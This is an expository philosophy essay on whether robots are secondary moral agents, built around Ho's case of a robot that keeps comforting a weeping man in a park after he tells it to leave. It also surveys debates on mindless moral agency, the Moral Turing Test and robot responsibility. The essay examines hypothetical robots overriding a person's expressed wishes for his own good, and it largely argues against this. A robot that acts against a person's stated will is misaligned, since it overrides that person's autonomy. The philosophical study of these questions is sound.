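# Robots as Secondary Agents in the Moral Community, and the Limits on Their Interference with Human Autonomy

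## What does it mean to call a robot a secondary agent?

Robot ethics is the part of moral philosophy about how robots should behave towards people and how people should treat robots. One of its questions is whether a robot may do whatever a human may do in the same situation, and in particular whether it may overrule people for their own good. Some philosophers accept that a robot could follow moral rules as reliably as a person but deny that it would have all of a person's permissions. In their view, robots are secondary moral agents.

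A man sits alone in a park with his head in his hands, weeping. A woman who does not know him stops and tries to comfort him. He tells her to go away, but she stays and tries again more gently. In a second case, a robot comes upon the man by chance instead of the woman. It says the same words in the same tone, and he tells it to go away too. May the woman stay and keep trying to comfort him, and may the robot?

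Tsung-Hsing Ho, a philosopher at National Chung Cheng University in Taiwan, devised this case in *Reflection on the Moral Anthropomorphism of Robots* (2020), a paper written in Chinese (*反思機器人的道德擬人主義*). It is his milder variant of a case about a man intent on suicide. When a life is at stake, the good of saving it may be enough to justify anyone who steps in, and differences between rescuers are hard to see. In the park, as far as anyone can tell, nobody will die if the stranger walks on, so smaller considerations can decide whether stepping in is justified.

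### The terms

According to Nyholm and colleagues (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, researchers who define robots usually describe embodied machines that perform some task, using sensors to take in information about their surroundings and actuators to respond. A robot vacuum cleaner fits this description because it detects furniture and steers round it. The robot in the park would be a social robot, one its makers designed to interact with people in interpersonal ways.

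A moral agent is a being whose conduct others can judge right or wrong. A driver who forces a cyclist off the road acts wrongly, unlike a branch that falls in the cyclist's path. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent must also have a mind or be responsible for what it does. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. Parents can wrong a newborn baby by neglecting it, but nothing the baby does is right or wrong, so the baby is a patient and not an agent. The robots Ho has in mind are agents, but nobody can wrong them, or at most they count for much less than persons and sentient animals do. A vandal who kicked the robot in the park would mainly wrong its owner.

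The moral community consists of those who can make moral demands on one another and hold one another to them. Two colleagues both belong to it, for example, because either can complain if the other takes credit for shared work. Some writers define the community more widely, including Yang Tongjin (2020), whose *道德关怀范围的持续扩展* (roughly, "the continuing expansion of the scope of moral concern") counts moral patients as members too. On Yang's account, environmental ethics extended membership to nonhuman natural beings, and robot ethics has since extended it to robots, as patients and in some cases as agents. A robot could be a member in this wide sense without being able to make moral demands on anyone. The narrow sense matters more in the park case, because the man has told his visitor to leave and the question is whether the visitor has any say.

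Ho uses "person" to mean someone who has desires, emotions, feelings and self-awareness, and who can plan and look forward to their own future. A woman who saves for her retirement and dreads growing old, for example, meets all these conditions. Ho acknowledges that personhood is a hard philosophical problem, and he stipulates these features without arguing for them.

Human autonomy means governing one's own life by one's own choices. A patient who hears the risks of an operation and turns it down exercises autonomy, whether or not the decision is wise. Engineers call a robot autonomous if it works without human supervision. A robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous in this sense, though it has no life of its own to govern. The two meanings are easy to confuse because robots that are autonomous in the engineers' sense are the ones that might interfere with human autonomy. According to Ho, makers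 have to reduce human control to make a robot more efficient, but the more they reduce it, the more people worry about what the robot will do to them. This dilemma explains the interest in robots that conform to moral rules without supervision.

Paternalism is interfering with someone against their will for their own good. A woman acts paternalistically if she pours her husband's whisky down the sink to save his liver, but not if she hides his car keys to protect other drivers. Staying with the man in the park is paternalistic because he has said he wants to be alone and the visitor stays for his sake. It is a weak instance, because he can get up and leave.

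Most people think some paternalism is permissible and some is not, and philosophers work out which by weighing reasons. A pro tanto reason counts for or against an act, but other reasons can outweigh it. Ho imagines someone hurrying for a train to keep an appointment who sees a person lying unconscious and bleeding. The injury is a stronger reason to stop than the appointment is to hurry on, but the appointment still counts, and the traveller still owes an apology to whoever was waiting.

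Reasons can also be agent-neutral or agent-relative. An agent-neutral reason applies to anyone in a position to act, whereas an agent-relative reason applies only to some agents, because of their relationship to the person concerned. Ho gives the example of a boy with badly decayed teeth who cries and refuses to sit in the dentist's chair. Persuasion fails, and his father holds him down until the dentist has finished. Suppose a classmate's mother had held him down instead, and the father had neither asked her to nor agreed. She would have helped the boy's teeth and overridden his will just as much as the father did, so the agent-neutral reasons are the same for both adults. Anyone who thinks that the father may do this and the other woman may not must therefore point to a further reason, most obviously that he is the boy's father.

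Two agents can have unequal reasons to act and still be permitted to do the same thing. Ho's later paper, *Moral difference between humans and robots* (2022), describes a girl who is drowning while her father and a stranger, both good swimmers, stand on the bank. Either is permitted to save her, but the father has the stronger reason, and people might well criticise him if he waited to see whether the stranger would jump in first. So when two agents have unequal reasons, one may be forbidden to do what the other is permitted to do, or both may be permitted to act but one may be the more fitting person to do so. Both possibilities also arise when one of the agents is a robot.

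A machine without a mind can have reasons in Ho's normative sense, which are facts that support an act whether or not the agent thinks about them. The father probably dives in without deliberating, but the facts that he can swim and that the girl is his daughter still support his diving in. In the same sense, there is reason for a robot on the bank to pull her out. If it stands idle, its conduct is morally faulty even though no deliberation has gone wrong inside it.

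### Derived agency and reduced standing

Writers have called several kinds of thing "secondary agents", usually meaning that the thing's agency comes from someone else. Patricia Werhane, in *Corporate Moral Agency and the Responsibility to Respect Human Rights*, applies the term to companies. She argues that a company is not a moral person, because it can act only through the people who act on its behalf. But it is also more than a group of individuals, because much of what it does cannot be divided among them. She cites the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, which killed eleven workers. One firm built the rig, another owned and operated it and leased it to BP, and thousands of people had some part in its construction and safety. Nobody could trace them all, so people hold the companies responsible. Still, a company takes moral considerations into account only if the people in it do, and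 for Werhane this dependence makes its agency secondary.

In *Art and Agency* (1998), the anthropologist Alfred Gell calls artefacts secondary agents. Primary agents are beings with intentions, and they make their agency felt through secondary agents such as dolls, cars, weapons and works of art. His hardest example is the landmines that Pol Pot's soldiers laid in Cambodia. The soldiers could have acted differently, while the mines were bound to explode when someone trod on them, and Gell holds the soldiers morally responsible. He still counts the mines as secondary agents, because without them the soldiers would not have been the agents they were. When Gell writes of the "second-class agency" of artefacts, he is describing where that agency originates rather than ranking it. He thinks a girl's doll, for example, mainly channels the girl's own agency.

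People can say something similar about robots, which act on programs that humans wrote and for purposes that humans chose. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, discusses Sven Nyholm's suggestion that current AI systems probably have only "supervised agency", and asks who is responsible when such systems do harm. That is an important question about derived agency, but it is different from the question about the man in the park.

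There, "secondary" has to do with standing, which means being in a position to interfere with, blame or make demands on someone, regardless of whether the act would do good. A secondary agent in this sense is subject to moral norms but has fewer permissions and less standing than a person. A lodger in a family's house, for example, must keep the house rules, and the family can rightly complain if he breaks them. The parents may forbid their teenage son to go out on a school night, but the lodger may not, even if it would do the son good. He lacks the parents' standing, although his agency does not derive from theirs.

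Werhane infers that because a company's agency is derived, its moral rights are narrower than those of human beings and must not take precedence over them. Ho's case against robots, by contrast, does not depend on their agency being derived or on their being made in a factory. A manufactured being with feelings and plans for its own life would be a person, and his argument would not apply to it. Evidence that a robot decides for itself, without a human controlling it, would therefore show that its agency is less derived, but it would not raise its standing.

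### Equal agents, secondary agents or no agents

If robots are equal agents, the woman and the robot in the park have the same reasons to stay or go, and the robot may do whatever she may do in the same situation. Their situations would differ if one of them were more likely to frighten the man. This answer is appealing because, if a robot's conduct meets human moral standards, it is natural to hold it to those standards and no others. Some of the writers Ho cites expect robots to behave more morally than people one day, and then to serve as their teachers or even their guardians.

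On the view that robots are secondary agents, the robot in the park can act rightly or wrongly, but it may be wrong for the robot to stay even if it would not be wrong for the woman to. Ho accepts this view, and thinks that the woman may go on comforting the man but the robot should not, because she and the man take part in a relationship between human beings that does not include the robot. The view can still allow robots to interfere a great deal, since lacking a reason that a human would have matters only when the robot's other reasons are not enough to justify interfering.

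Others deny that robots are moral agents of any kind. Brey (2014) calls artefacts "moral factors", which have moral implications as parts of a network of people and things but are not moral agents, though he allows that some future robots may resemble human moral agents. Seumas Miller, writing about robots that work alongside people, argues that if robots are not moral agents, they face a barrier to having institutional rights and duties, and therefore institutional roles. A robot that patrolled the park would then be doing a keeper's work without having the institutional role of keeper.

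Even if the robot is not an agent, and so strictly speaking is neither permitted nor forbidden to stay, much of the problem remains. People built the robot and sent it into the park, and they had to decide whether it would leave when told to. We can ask whether they may put a machine there that keeps talking to a weeping man after he has sent it away, and whether the answer is the same for a human employee with the same instructions. The comparison between the woman and the robot then becomes a comparison between two things a park authority might do, which are sending a person with instructions to stay and sending a robot built to stay.

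### Ho's two papers

The phrase "secondary agent" is a label for the position, not Ho's own term. He comes closest to it in the 2020 paper, where he remarks that robots should not count as agents on a par with humans. He is arguing there against what he calls moral anthropomorphism, the claim that robots do not differ in essence from humans as moral agents, so every moral reason and principle that holds for humans also holds for robots. This differs from everyday anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human qualities in machines. An engineer could see no human qualities in a robot and still program it on the assumption that whatever is right for a human is right for the robot.

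The 2022 paper, published in *AI and Society*, argues against the equivalence thesis, the claim that a human and a robot in the same situation have the same moral reasons. This formulation is more exact than the earlier paper's. To refute it, Ho needs to find only one reason that humans have and robots lack, even if that reason does not change the verdict in any particular case. The 2022 paper also discusses blame, whereas the earlier one discussed only paternalism. In the undated abstract of a talk, *Don't Save Me, Let Me Die!*, Ho goes much further and calls it "morally wrong and psychologically unacceptable" for robots to interfere with human autonomy. The papers do not support so broad a claim, since both allow that saving a life may justify a robot in stopping a suicide.

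Both papers concern robots without personhood, such as the ordinary household robots in the film *I, Robot*, which obey moral rules and act without orders. The argument excludes the one robot in the film that has self-consciousness. Ho thinks that people should not build such robots, since they would be entitled to human rights and nobody could justly make them work. He also sets aside robots bought for a special purpose such as nursing, whose buyers may have consented to some interference in advance, and he compares robots with human strangers, not with friends or parents. He claims only that robots able to pass for morally competent adults are possible, not that they exist, and adds that the makers of self-driving cars and care robots face the same design question on a smaller scale. Throughout, he assumes a behaviourist conception of moral agency, on which a robot is a moral agent if its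 conduct conforms to moral norms, whatever produces that conduct.

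## Can a machine without a mind be a moral agent?

The behaviourist conception that Ho assumes goes against ordinary usage. People who call someone a moral agent usually have in mind somebody who can mean well or badly and knows what they are doing. Ho contrasts his assumption with the psychological conception, on which a moral agent must be able to respond to moral reasons or justify its moral judgments. He grants that the psychological conception may be closer to what philosophers and laypeople mean, but he uses the behaviourist one because good conduct is all that people need from a robot that functions unsupervised.

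Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, think that calling a mindless machine a moral agent is more than a convenient way of talking. They defend a "mind-less morality" in which something can do good or evil without free will, mental states or responsibility for what it does.

### Mindless morality

Floridi and Sanders begin by arguing that whether something counts as an agent depends on which of its features an observer takes into account. They call a set of such features a level of abstraction. Three people talking about a used car may each describe it at a different level, with a buyer mentioning the single previous owner, a mechanic the replacement engine, and an economist the resale value. At a very abstract level, even people and earthquakes can look alike, since both change their surroundings. A useful account of agency therefore needs a level that includes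 more features, and Floridi and Sanders propose one with three criteria.

Suppose a large shop uses a robot to carry parcels across a crowded floor from the storeroom to a collection counter. A customer sees it brake when a child runs out. This is interactivity, which means responding to a stimulus by changing state. The robot also stops work and goes to its charger when nobody is near and nothing has prompted it. This is autonomy in their sense, the ability to change state without a stimulus. A regular customer also notices that, after several near-collisions by the tills on Saturdays, the robot has begun to go round by the wall on that day. The rule by which it picks its route seems to have changed with experience, which is adaptability. The robot has shown all three, so it is an agent at the regular customer's level of abstraction.

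An engineer who can read the robot's memory may disagree. To her, the robot has always followed the same rule, which is to take the route with the lowest stored collision score, and only the scores have changed. At her level the robot does not adapt and so is not an agent. Floridi and Sanders accept this consequence. One of their examples is a noughts-and-crosses player that Donald Michie made from some 300 matchboxes filled with coloured beads. After each game he took out beads for moves that had led to a loss and added beads for moves that had led to a win. Someone who follows the results over many games sees a player that learns, but looking inside the boxes shows beads being added and removed by a fixed rule.

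On Floridi and Sanders's account, a machine can stop being an agent because somebody has read its code, which is a strange result. *Levels of abstraction and morality*, a critical chapter on the method, objects more generally that the account makes moral agents essentially systems seen at one particular level of abstraction. Floridi and Sanders can answer that some levels suit a purpose better than others, and that people judge one another at a level that leaves out the workings of the brain. A woman's adaptability would also vanish at the level of a neuroscientist who could predict everything she did from the state of her brain. This is a good reply to anyone who would apply the test only to machines, but it means that whether a robot is an agent depends on the level at which it is viewed.

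On their account, an agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. The delivery robot qualifies because it can knock down a frail customer or wait for him to pass. Whether it is a good or bad moral agent depends on a threshold. The shop might measure danger as *v*/*d*, where *v* is the robot's speed towards the nearest person in metres per second and *d* is the distance between them in metres. It might set a tolerance of 0.5, which leaves at least two seconds before contact. At one metre per second, a robot heading towards a customer four metres away scores 0.25, which is acceptable, but at a distance of one metre it scores 1, which exceeds the tolerance.

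Floridi and Sanders call an agent morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. By this measure, a single pass too close to a customer makes the robot evil. The shop could choose a more lenient function, such as the percentage of passes that come too close. Floridi and Sanders suggest something similar for an email filter that sometimes discards the wrong message. Either way, people have to use their own moral judgement to decide how much danger to customers is too much.

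They do not mean the word "evil" to suggest guilt. They distinguish accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for a good or bad action if it is the source of that action, but it is responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a buried climber is the source of a good deed, even though the dog treats the search as a game. Oedipus was the source of his father's death, even though he tried hard to avoid it. If the delivery robot injures a customer, the shop has reason to trace the injury to the robot and correct, disconnect or scrap it, but nobody has reason to scold it.

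### The Moral Turing Test

Applying the behaviourist conception requires a standard for how good a machine's conduct must be to qualify it as a moral agent. In *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000), Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser considered adapting Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. In Turing's test, a judge exchanges written messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. In the Moral Turing Test, the conversation is about morality, and the machine passes if the judge cannot identify it.

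A robot might fail this test because its answers are noticeably better than the human's, so the three also described a comparative version, in which the judge decides which of the two is more moral. A robot might also talk well about ethics without behaving well. The judge could instead compare what the two do, which is how Ho explains the test. A self-driving car passes the test for driving if nobody can distinguish its driving from that of a morally good human driver. A robot that did as well in every part of daily life would be what Ho calls a whole moral agent.

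On the behaviourist conception, passing the moral Turing test is enough to make a robot a moral agent, whereas on the psychological conception it is at best evidence that the robot is one. Colin Allen distinguished following moral principles from understanding them when he wrote, in *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011), that machines able to follow such principles seemed remote, "let alone understanding them". The test remains in dispute. Bohn defends it in *The Moral Turing Test*. Diane Proudfoot published a comparison with Turing's original test in 2024, and Bohn published a reply defending the moral version the following year.

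The test also explains why the equivalence thesis seems natural. It takes human conduct as its standard and ignores everything else about the agents, so it does not distinguish between a human and a robot who both pass. Ho adds that once robots surpass humans, they will set the standard, as the program AlphaGo did for the Go masters who now study its games. It is then easy to suppose that the same moral reasons apply to humans and robots. But that claim needs a separate argument, because a judge who compared only the conduct of the two adults at the dentist's would not learn which one was the boy's father.

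### Arguments for requiring a mind

Those who think moral agency requires more than good conduct disagree about what else it requires. Many of the replies to them come from functionalists, who hold that a state is a belief or an intention because of the role it plays. In her Oxford doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) imagines an extraterrestrial called TJ who speaks English and interacts with people, and asks whether TJ's moral status would change if its brain turned out to be made of gummy worms. A functionalist would say that it need not, provided the gummy worms performed the same functions as neurons.

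In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, Himma starts from accountability. He argues that a moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely, which someone cannot do if another person's injection has put them in an uncontrollable rage. It must also know right from wrong, which requires moral concepts, a grasp of basic principles, and the ability to recognize the facts that make a principle relevant and to apply the principle in clear cases. Himma grants that none of these conditions mentions consciousness, but he thinks it reasonable to believe that they all presuppose it. He says it is rational to praise or censure only beings that can feel such things as pride and shame.

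Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, accepts that some praise would be out of place. Thanking a robot to make it happy is pointless if it cannot be happy. But a robot that helps a stranger because it is the right thing to do may still deserve credit. Semler distinguishes deserving praise from benefiting from it, and Himma's remark about pride and shame does not show that the two must go together. Himma's disagreement with Floridi and Sanders is partly verbal, since they also think it would be ridiculous to praise or blame the delivery robot. They conclude that an agent can be moral without being responsible, while he concludes that the robot is not a moral agent.

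Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents. In her view, what they do matters morally because people design them for a purpose and other people use them, but they form no intentions of their own. A delivery robot goes to the counter because somebody wanted parcels there. A functionalist can reply that intending largely consists of having a plan and working out the means to an end. On this account, a sufficiently sophisticated robot could form intentions whatever the source of its ends, just as employees do when they pursue ends set by their employers.

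Johnson's argument is more persuasive as a warning about whom to hold responsible. Susan and Michael Anderson, who develop ethical machines, share the concern. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), they say a machine can make ethical decisions and act on them without being a "full ethical agent", since it lacks whatever makes humans responsible. They welcome this, because they want machines that cannot act unethically and want the people who design and build them to take any blame. Floridi and Sanders point out that large teams write software, often with bought-in components, and that the software may alter itself in use, so there may be no individual to hold responsible. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) addresses the hardest version of this problem, whether a designer stops being responsible for an agent that rewrites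 its own program. Identifying the robot as the source of an injury does not settle that question, and it need not relieve the manufacturer of responsibility.

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä (2019) argue that a programmed robot is not responsible for what it does, because its values are not really its own. Suppose someone secretly altered a woman's brain overnight, so that she woke with new values and acted on them with conviction. Many philosophers would say that she was not responsible for what she did next, however well she reasoned, and Hakli and Mäkelä think the robot is in a similar position. Some functionalists would deny that history matters and judge the woman by what she can now do, including whether she can examine her new values and give them up. Others would say that nobody chooses their genes or upbringing. The comparison is also imperfect, because the woman lost values of her own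 and the robot had none to lose. But even if Hakli and Mäkelä are right that robots are not responsible, Floridi and Sanders never claimed that machines were.

Kant's followers have a related objection. For Kant, a moral agent governs itself by a law it gives itself, whereas a robot follows rules that engineers gave it. In *Autonomous Reboot*, White discusses Ryan Tonkens's argument that engineers who want a perfectly reliable robot cannot also make it free in Kant's sense, because anything free in that sense could sometimes act wrongly. Tonkens adds that if they made a free robot, they would wrong it by manufacturing it merely as a means to their own ends. White believes that machines could govern themselves and would then be entitled to the rights of persons. Ho's robots do not govern themselves in this way, so on the Kantian view they are not moral agents, however well they behave.

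Carissa Véliz took the argument from consciousness furthest in a 2021 paper that calls algorithms "moral zombies". In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that functions exactly like a human being but experiences nothing. Véliz argues that a moral agent has to feel the pull of moral reasons. It need not have experienced every kind of pain, but it cannot act as a competent moral agent does without some sense of what pleasure and pain are like.

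### Agency without consciousness

Semler treats Véliz, one of her two thesis supervisors, as a main opponent. Semler uses "consciousness" to mean phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of an experience, such as the way pain hurts. She accepts that a moral agent must be able to use information in memory and reasoning, but argues that it need not feel anything. She defends this claim for four capacities that she considers central to moral agency.

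The first is intentional action, which needs beliefs, desires and intentions. A traveller who believes that Switzerland is a country brings her passport, though holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. The second is having moral concepts. Here Semler faces an objection from Raffaele Rodogno, who compares someone without moral emotions to a blind person with a device for reading light frequencies. She can draw most of the inferences about colours that sighted people draw, but Rodogno thinks she misses those that depend on how colours look, such as the link between colours and moods. Semler replies that the blind person can learn that blue calms people, and even why, so it is implausible that she lacks the concept. Likewise, a robot could know that those in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad and that pain changes how people act, and lack only the knowledge of how pain feels.

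The third capacity is responsiveness to moral reasons. Semler imagines a man who can take a quick way home that will injure a bystander or a slower way that will injure nobody. To respond to moral reasons, he has to notice the injury, count it against the quick way, and be disposed to choose differently if the facts were different. Feelings help people do all of this, but fear and self-interest also mislead them, and people often decide what is right without being moved by emotion. Semler infers that feeling is one way of responding to reasons and that other ways could replace it.

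The fourth is moral understanding, where Semler's case is weakest. She borrows a list of abilities from Alison Hills, who holds that someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of it, give one in their own words and apply the reasoning to similar cases. None of these abilities obviously requires experience. People also understand wrongs they have never suffered. They can see why being a refugee matters without having been one, and they condemn cruelty to octopuses without knowing what it is like to be an octopus. But everyone in these examples has felt something at some time, which is all that Véliz requires. Semler admits this, and also that her claim is somewhat speculative because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness.

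Semler falls back on the example of a zombie that harms someone, explains why this was wrong and offers compensation. She asks why its lack of feeling should stop anyone from holding it responsible. Véliz can reply that they disagree about whether such a creature understands anything, and that describing its behaviour in more detail will not settle this. But Semler does press Véliz to explain how a slight acquaintance with pain enables someone to understand pains quite unlike it. One possible answer is that a being to which nothing has ever mattered could record that pain matters to others without grasping what mattering is. Semler would say that a robot can desire other people's welfare without feeling anything, so the argument depends on whether such a desire amounts to caring.

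Semler doesn't expect to convince people who hold theories of responsibility that give emotions a central place, such as P. F. Strawson's. They may take her argument as showing what a theory without emotions leaves out.

She requires a moral agent to have beliefs, intentions and understanding, as the psychological conception does, so her position is not behaviourism, though it is easily mistaken for it. She calls Floridi and Sanders's criteria "highly revisionary", and the delivery robot would meet their criteria but not hers. In her thesis, completed in January 2025, she also argues that the language models and reinforcement learning systems of the time were not agents because they had no mental states. She argues this both on theories that treat beliefs as internal representations and on theories that treat having beliefs as behaving in the right patterns. Improvements in behaviour could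 eventually undermine her argument on the second kind of theory, but would not by themselves undermine it on the first. If she is right about consciousness, a robot with no feelings could one day be a full moral agent, responsible for its actions, and people who reject behaviourism would also face Ho's question about what it may do.

### Storms, paint and permissions

Behaviourism may seem to count too many things as moral agents. If a moral agent need only cause effects that people can judge morally, a storm that drowns a village would seem to be one. Floridi and Sanders can reply that a hurricane fails one of their criteria. It draws heat from the sea, cooling the water, and it can change through internal processes, but it does not learn. However, someone who saw only its track on a map might think that its rule of movement had changed when it met colder water. To exclude the storm, Floridi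 and Sanders must also say that the map is a poor level at which to look for agents. They accept other odd cases. At one level, they count as an agent a paint whose electrical properties change when vibrations threaten to crack the structure beneath it, so the paint would apparently be a moral agent too if it saved a bridge.

A bad effect is different from a wrong act. In *Artificial Evil*, Floridi and Sanders recall the traditional division between moral evil, such as torture, which comes from human agency, and natural evil, such as floods and disease. They propose another kind for the harm that artificial agents do. A flood can do terrible harm, but nobody thinks the water acted wrongly. A behaviourist who says that a robot acted wrongly has to explain how the robot differs from the flood. The best available explanation is that the robot is subject to norms that it can follow, as its conduct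 on other occasions shows.

Ho replies in a footnote that if storms count as agents, that is a problem for behaviourism, and he aims only to criticise a thesis that behaviourism makes plausible. In any case, the equivalence thesis concerns agents that can perform as morally as humans do, and storms cannot. This reply is enough for his purposes, but it does not defend the definition. It also suggests that the Moral Turing Test, which no storm or tin of paint would pass, captures what behaviourists have in mind better than the power to cause good and harm does.

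Semler's thesis offers a way to sort such cases. In her example, Tommy destroys Marvin's house, and how we should judge this depends on whether Tommy is a gust of wind, a giraffe or a human being. Semler distinguishes agents whose acts can be morally wrong from agents who can also be responsible for them, much as Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. She sets stricter conditions for both than they do, and thinks that the AI systems she examined fell far short of meeting them.

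Suppose the delivery robot meets whichever standard of moral agency one prefers. It sees a customer take a bottle of whisky from the shelf, and recognises him as someone who has told the staff he is trying to stop drinking. Should it roll into his path and try to talk him out of it? If the robot is a moral agent in the thin sense, intervening could be right or wrong, but neither the thin sense nor a richer conception settles which. Semler's own example is a robot judge. If moral agency does not require consciousness, opponents of robot judges cannot simply object that a machine without consciousness is not a moral agent. They must explain why such an agent should not pass sentence. She thinks such explanations may exist, because a lack of consciousness can disqualify a moral agent from some roles in the moral community.

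## What speaks for and against a secondary place for robots in the moral community?

Suppose a friend promises to help a tenant move out of his flat, but stays in a sports bar to watch the end of a match. The tenant resents it when he finds out why. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, uses a similar case to examine what resentment does. If the tenant had booked a removal robot instead, and it had gone to a customer who booked later, could he hold it to the agreement as he could his friend? The robot may be a moral agent by one of the disputed definitions and still have no place among those who make demands on one another.

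### The argument for full membership

Gogoshin argues that some robots could have such a place. She takes her method from P. F. Strawson, who understood responsibility by looking at how people actually hold one another responsible, through responses such as gratitude and resentment. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A responsible agent is one with the capacities that our practices of praise and blame look for.
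2. Those practices track and train conduct, and they do not reliably reach the reasons behind it.
3. So anything that can reliably behave as moral norms require is a responsible agent.
4. Some robots could do this.
5. Responsible agents are members of the moral community, so those robots would be members.

The claim about conduct and reasons needs the most defence. Nobody can see another person's motives, and people seldom ask about them unless something has gone wrong. A neighbour who carries an old man's shopping to impress onlookers therefore gets the same thanks as one who carries it because the man is struggling. When people do ask, the answers are unreliable because we tend to make up our reasons afterwards.

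Gogoshin thinks that praise and blame also influence conduct by changing people. The friend in the bar already knew that he had promised, and breaking the promise would have been wrong even if the tenant had never found out. The tenant's resentment hurts, which gives the friend a further, non-moral reason to turn up next time. Parents reward and punish small children in much the same way, long before the children can understand why hitting their sister was wrong. If the training works, the good behaviour outlasts it, and nobody can tell from outside whether the grown child keeps promises because they matter or because breaking one once hurt. Gogoshin describes this as people programming one another. It works only if humans are sensitive to approval and disapproval, but a robot could conform by design, without needing to feel hurt by blame.

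Someone might object that a robot deserves no credit for conduct its makers built in. Gogoshin borrows a reply from Susan Wolf, who argued that a person incapable of cruelty can still deserve praise for being kind. Gogoshin defers to others on whether engineers can build moral norms into a machine, though she finds self-driving cars somewhat encouraging.

Gogoshin's argument moves too quickly from what people can observe to what they are judging. People observe behaviour but can use it to judge motives, as a doctor uses a thermometer reading to diagnose an infection. If a tenant learns that the friend who helped him move came only to copy the keys to the new house, he will take back his thanks, however carefully the friend carried the boxes. Gogoshin accepts that people care about motives, but she argues that our practices cannot identify them well enough for good motives to be a condition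 of membership, and that a stricter condition would probably exclude many present members. Excluding them would be a real drawback. But people usually presume that another adult can act for moral reasons, even if he often fails to, and they need not presume this of a machine when they know how it works.

The argument also implies, oddly, that a man who let his friends down every week would be less responsible than a robot that never did. Gogoshin holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity that makes someone responsible, even though others treat them as responsible. But the man's friends would blame him more each time, and the argument is supposed to use how people actually hold each other responsible as its evidence.

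Even if the argument succeeds, robots get only part of what membership normally involves. Blame needs someone to give it and someone to receive it, and Gogoshin concentrates on whether a robot could receive it. She also says that responsible agency does not by itself bring the rights that other members have because they are sentient or persons. So the tenant might hold the robot to its booking, but the robot could not necessarily complain if he cancelled without telling it.

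### Institutions that answer for robots

Suppose the removal robot turns up and drops a wardrobe on the tenant's foot. He can shout at it, but it feels no guilt, and he cannot punish or forgive it in a way that satisfies him. Gogoshin, drawing on Dina Babushkina and John Danaher, concedes that blaming robots would create a "blame vacuum" and could lead people to look for scapegoats.

She replies in part that someone can be responsible for a wrong even when it isn't appropriate to blame them. A stranger who overhears two colleagues quarrelling may think one of them has behaved badly and still have no business telling him off. Similarly, the robot could be responsible even if it never made sense for anyone to blame it.

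For the injured tenant, Gogoshin proposes "alternative accountability structures", social institutions that take responsibility where a wrongdoer cannot, for the sake of both sides. She also has human wrongdoers in mind, such as people struggling with addiction, mental disorder or poverty, who often cannot give their victims the apology or repair they want. An institution could help such a person make amends and behave better, or stand in for him, and his victim could turn to it for help. After the accident with the wardrobe, an institution might pay the tenant's medical bills, explain what happened and make sure that someone corrected the robot.

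Gogoshin suggests that engineers could build the robot to learn from people's angry reactions, so that it became less likely to repeat its mistake, and that robots might do repair work too dangerous for a human wrongdoer. She also thinks that a society should first examine the risks openly and agree which jobs robots ought to do. She concedes that without such an agreement, the blame vacuum is likely to cause serious problems.

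These institutions would be useful, but they leave the robot with little responsibility of its own. When an institution helps an addict repay what he stole, we can hope that he will one day make amends unaided. A robot without feelings may get better at moving wardrobes, but it will never feel the guilt that the tenant wants from it, so something else will always have to take the place of that guilt. The robot is then responsible only in the sense that it caused the injury and that someone can correct it. Floridi and Sanders already accepted this much for machines that they called accountable but not responsible.

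### The corporate model

People often hold companies responsible even though companies do not feel guilt. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, suggests treating some AI systems in the same way. His example, taken from Philip Pettit, is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the courts found nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List thinks that holding the company itself responsible might have closed this "responsibility gap". He expects similar gaps with AI, because a system may do harm even if its designers, owners and operators all took proper care.

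List points out that wanting someone to hold responsible for harm does not make an entity responsible, since a hurricane can also do damage that is nobody's fault. He therefore sets three conditions. The entity must be a moral agent, which for him means it can judge whether its choices are right or permissible and respond appropriately to those judgements. It must have the knowledge it needs to make those judgements, or reasonable access to that knowledge. It must also have enough control to choose between its options. A company with a working ethics committee can meet these conditions, because critics can give it reasons against a policy and it can change or defend the policy.

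List therefore asks for more than Gogoshin does. A removal robot that always kept its bookings, but could not assess a reason for breaking one, might be a responsible agent on Gogoshin's account but would not be on List's. List's standard is closer to what the tenant would want from the robot. The tenant would like to tell it that a promise to one customer is a reason not to accept another customer, and have this affect what it does. Fluent excuses would not be enough, because the system has to act on its moral judgements as well as state them.

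List thinks that no AI system had met the conditions by 2021, but that nothing about electronic hardware prevents one from doing so. Engineers could write moral constraints into a system, which would make its compliance easier to check, but someone would first have to express morality in a form that a machine can use. They could instead train the system on a large set of moral decisions, which might bring it closer to human judgement but would make it harder to verify in advance. Hakli and Mäkelä doubt that either method would be enough, because they think a machine with the relevant knowledge and control would still not seem to be a moral agent.

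List wants regulators to allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or legal representatives who take over their responsibility, are fit to be held responsible for what the systems do. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on his paper, objects that requiring moral AI is too demanding because there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that transferring liability to a group works only if there is already an independent reason to hold that group responsible. The second objection is more damaging because a contract that names the removal company as the robot's representative does not explain why the company deserves the blame.

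A responsible system might also have some rights. Companies can own property, make contracts and sue because they could not do their work otherwise, and List thinks the same reasoning could extend to AI. A 2017 European Parliament report had already recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would be responsible for making good any damage they caused. Such rights would exist for the sake of the people the robot served. List would consider a stronger moral status only for systems that became conscious, a possibility he calls very hypothetical. A robot that was responsible for its conduct and held a few useful rights, but did not matter for its own sake, would have something like a secondary place.

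### Places short of membership

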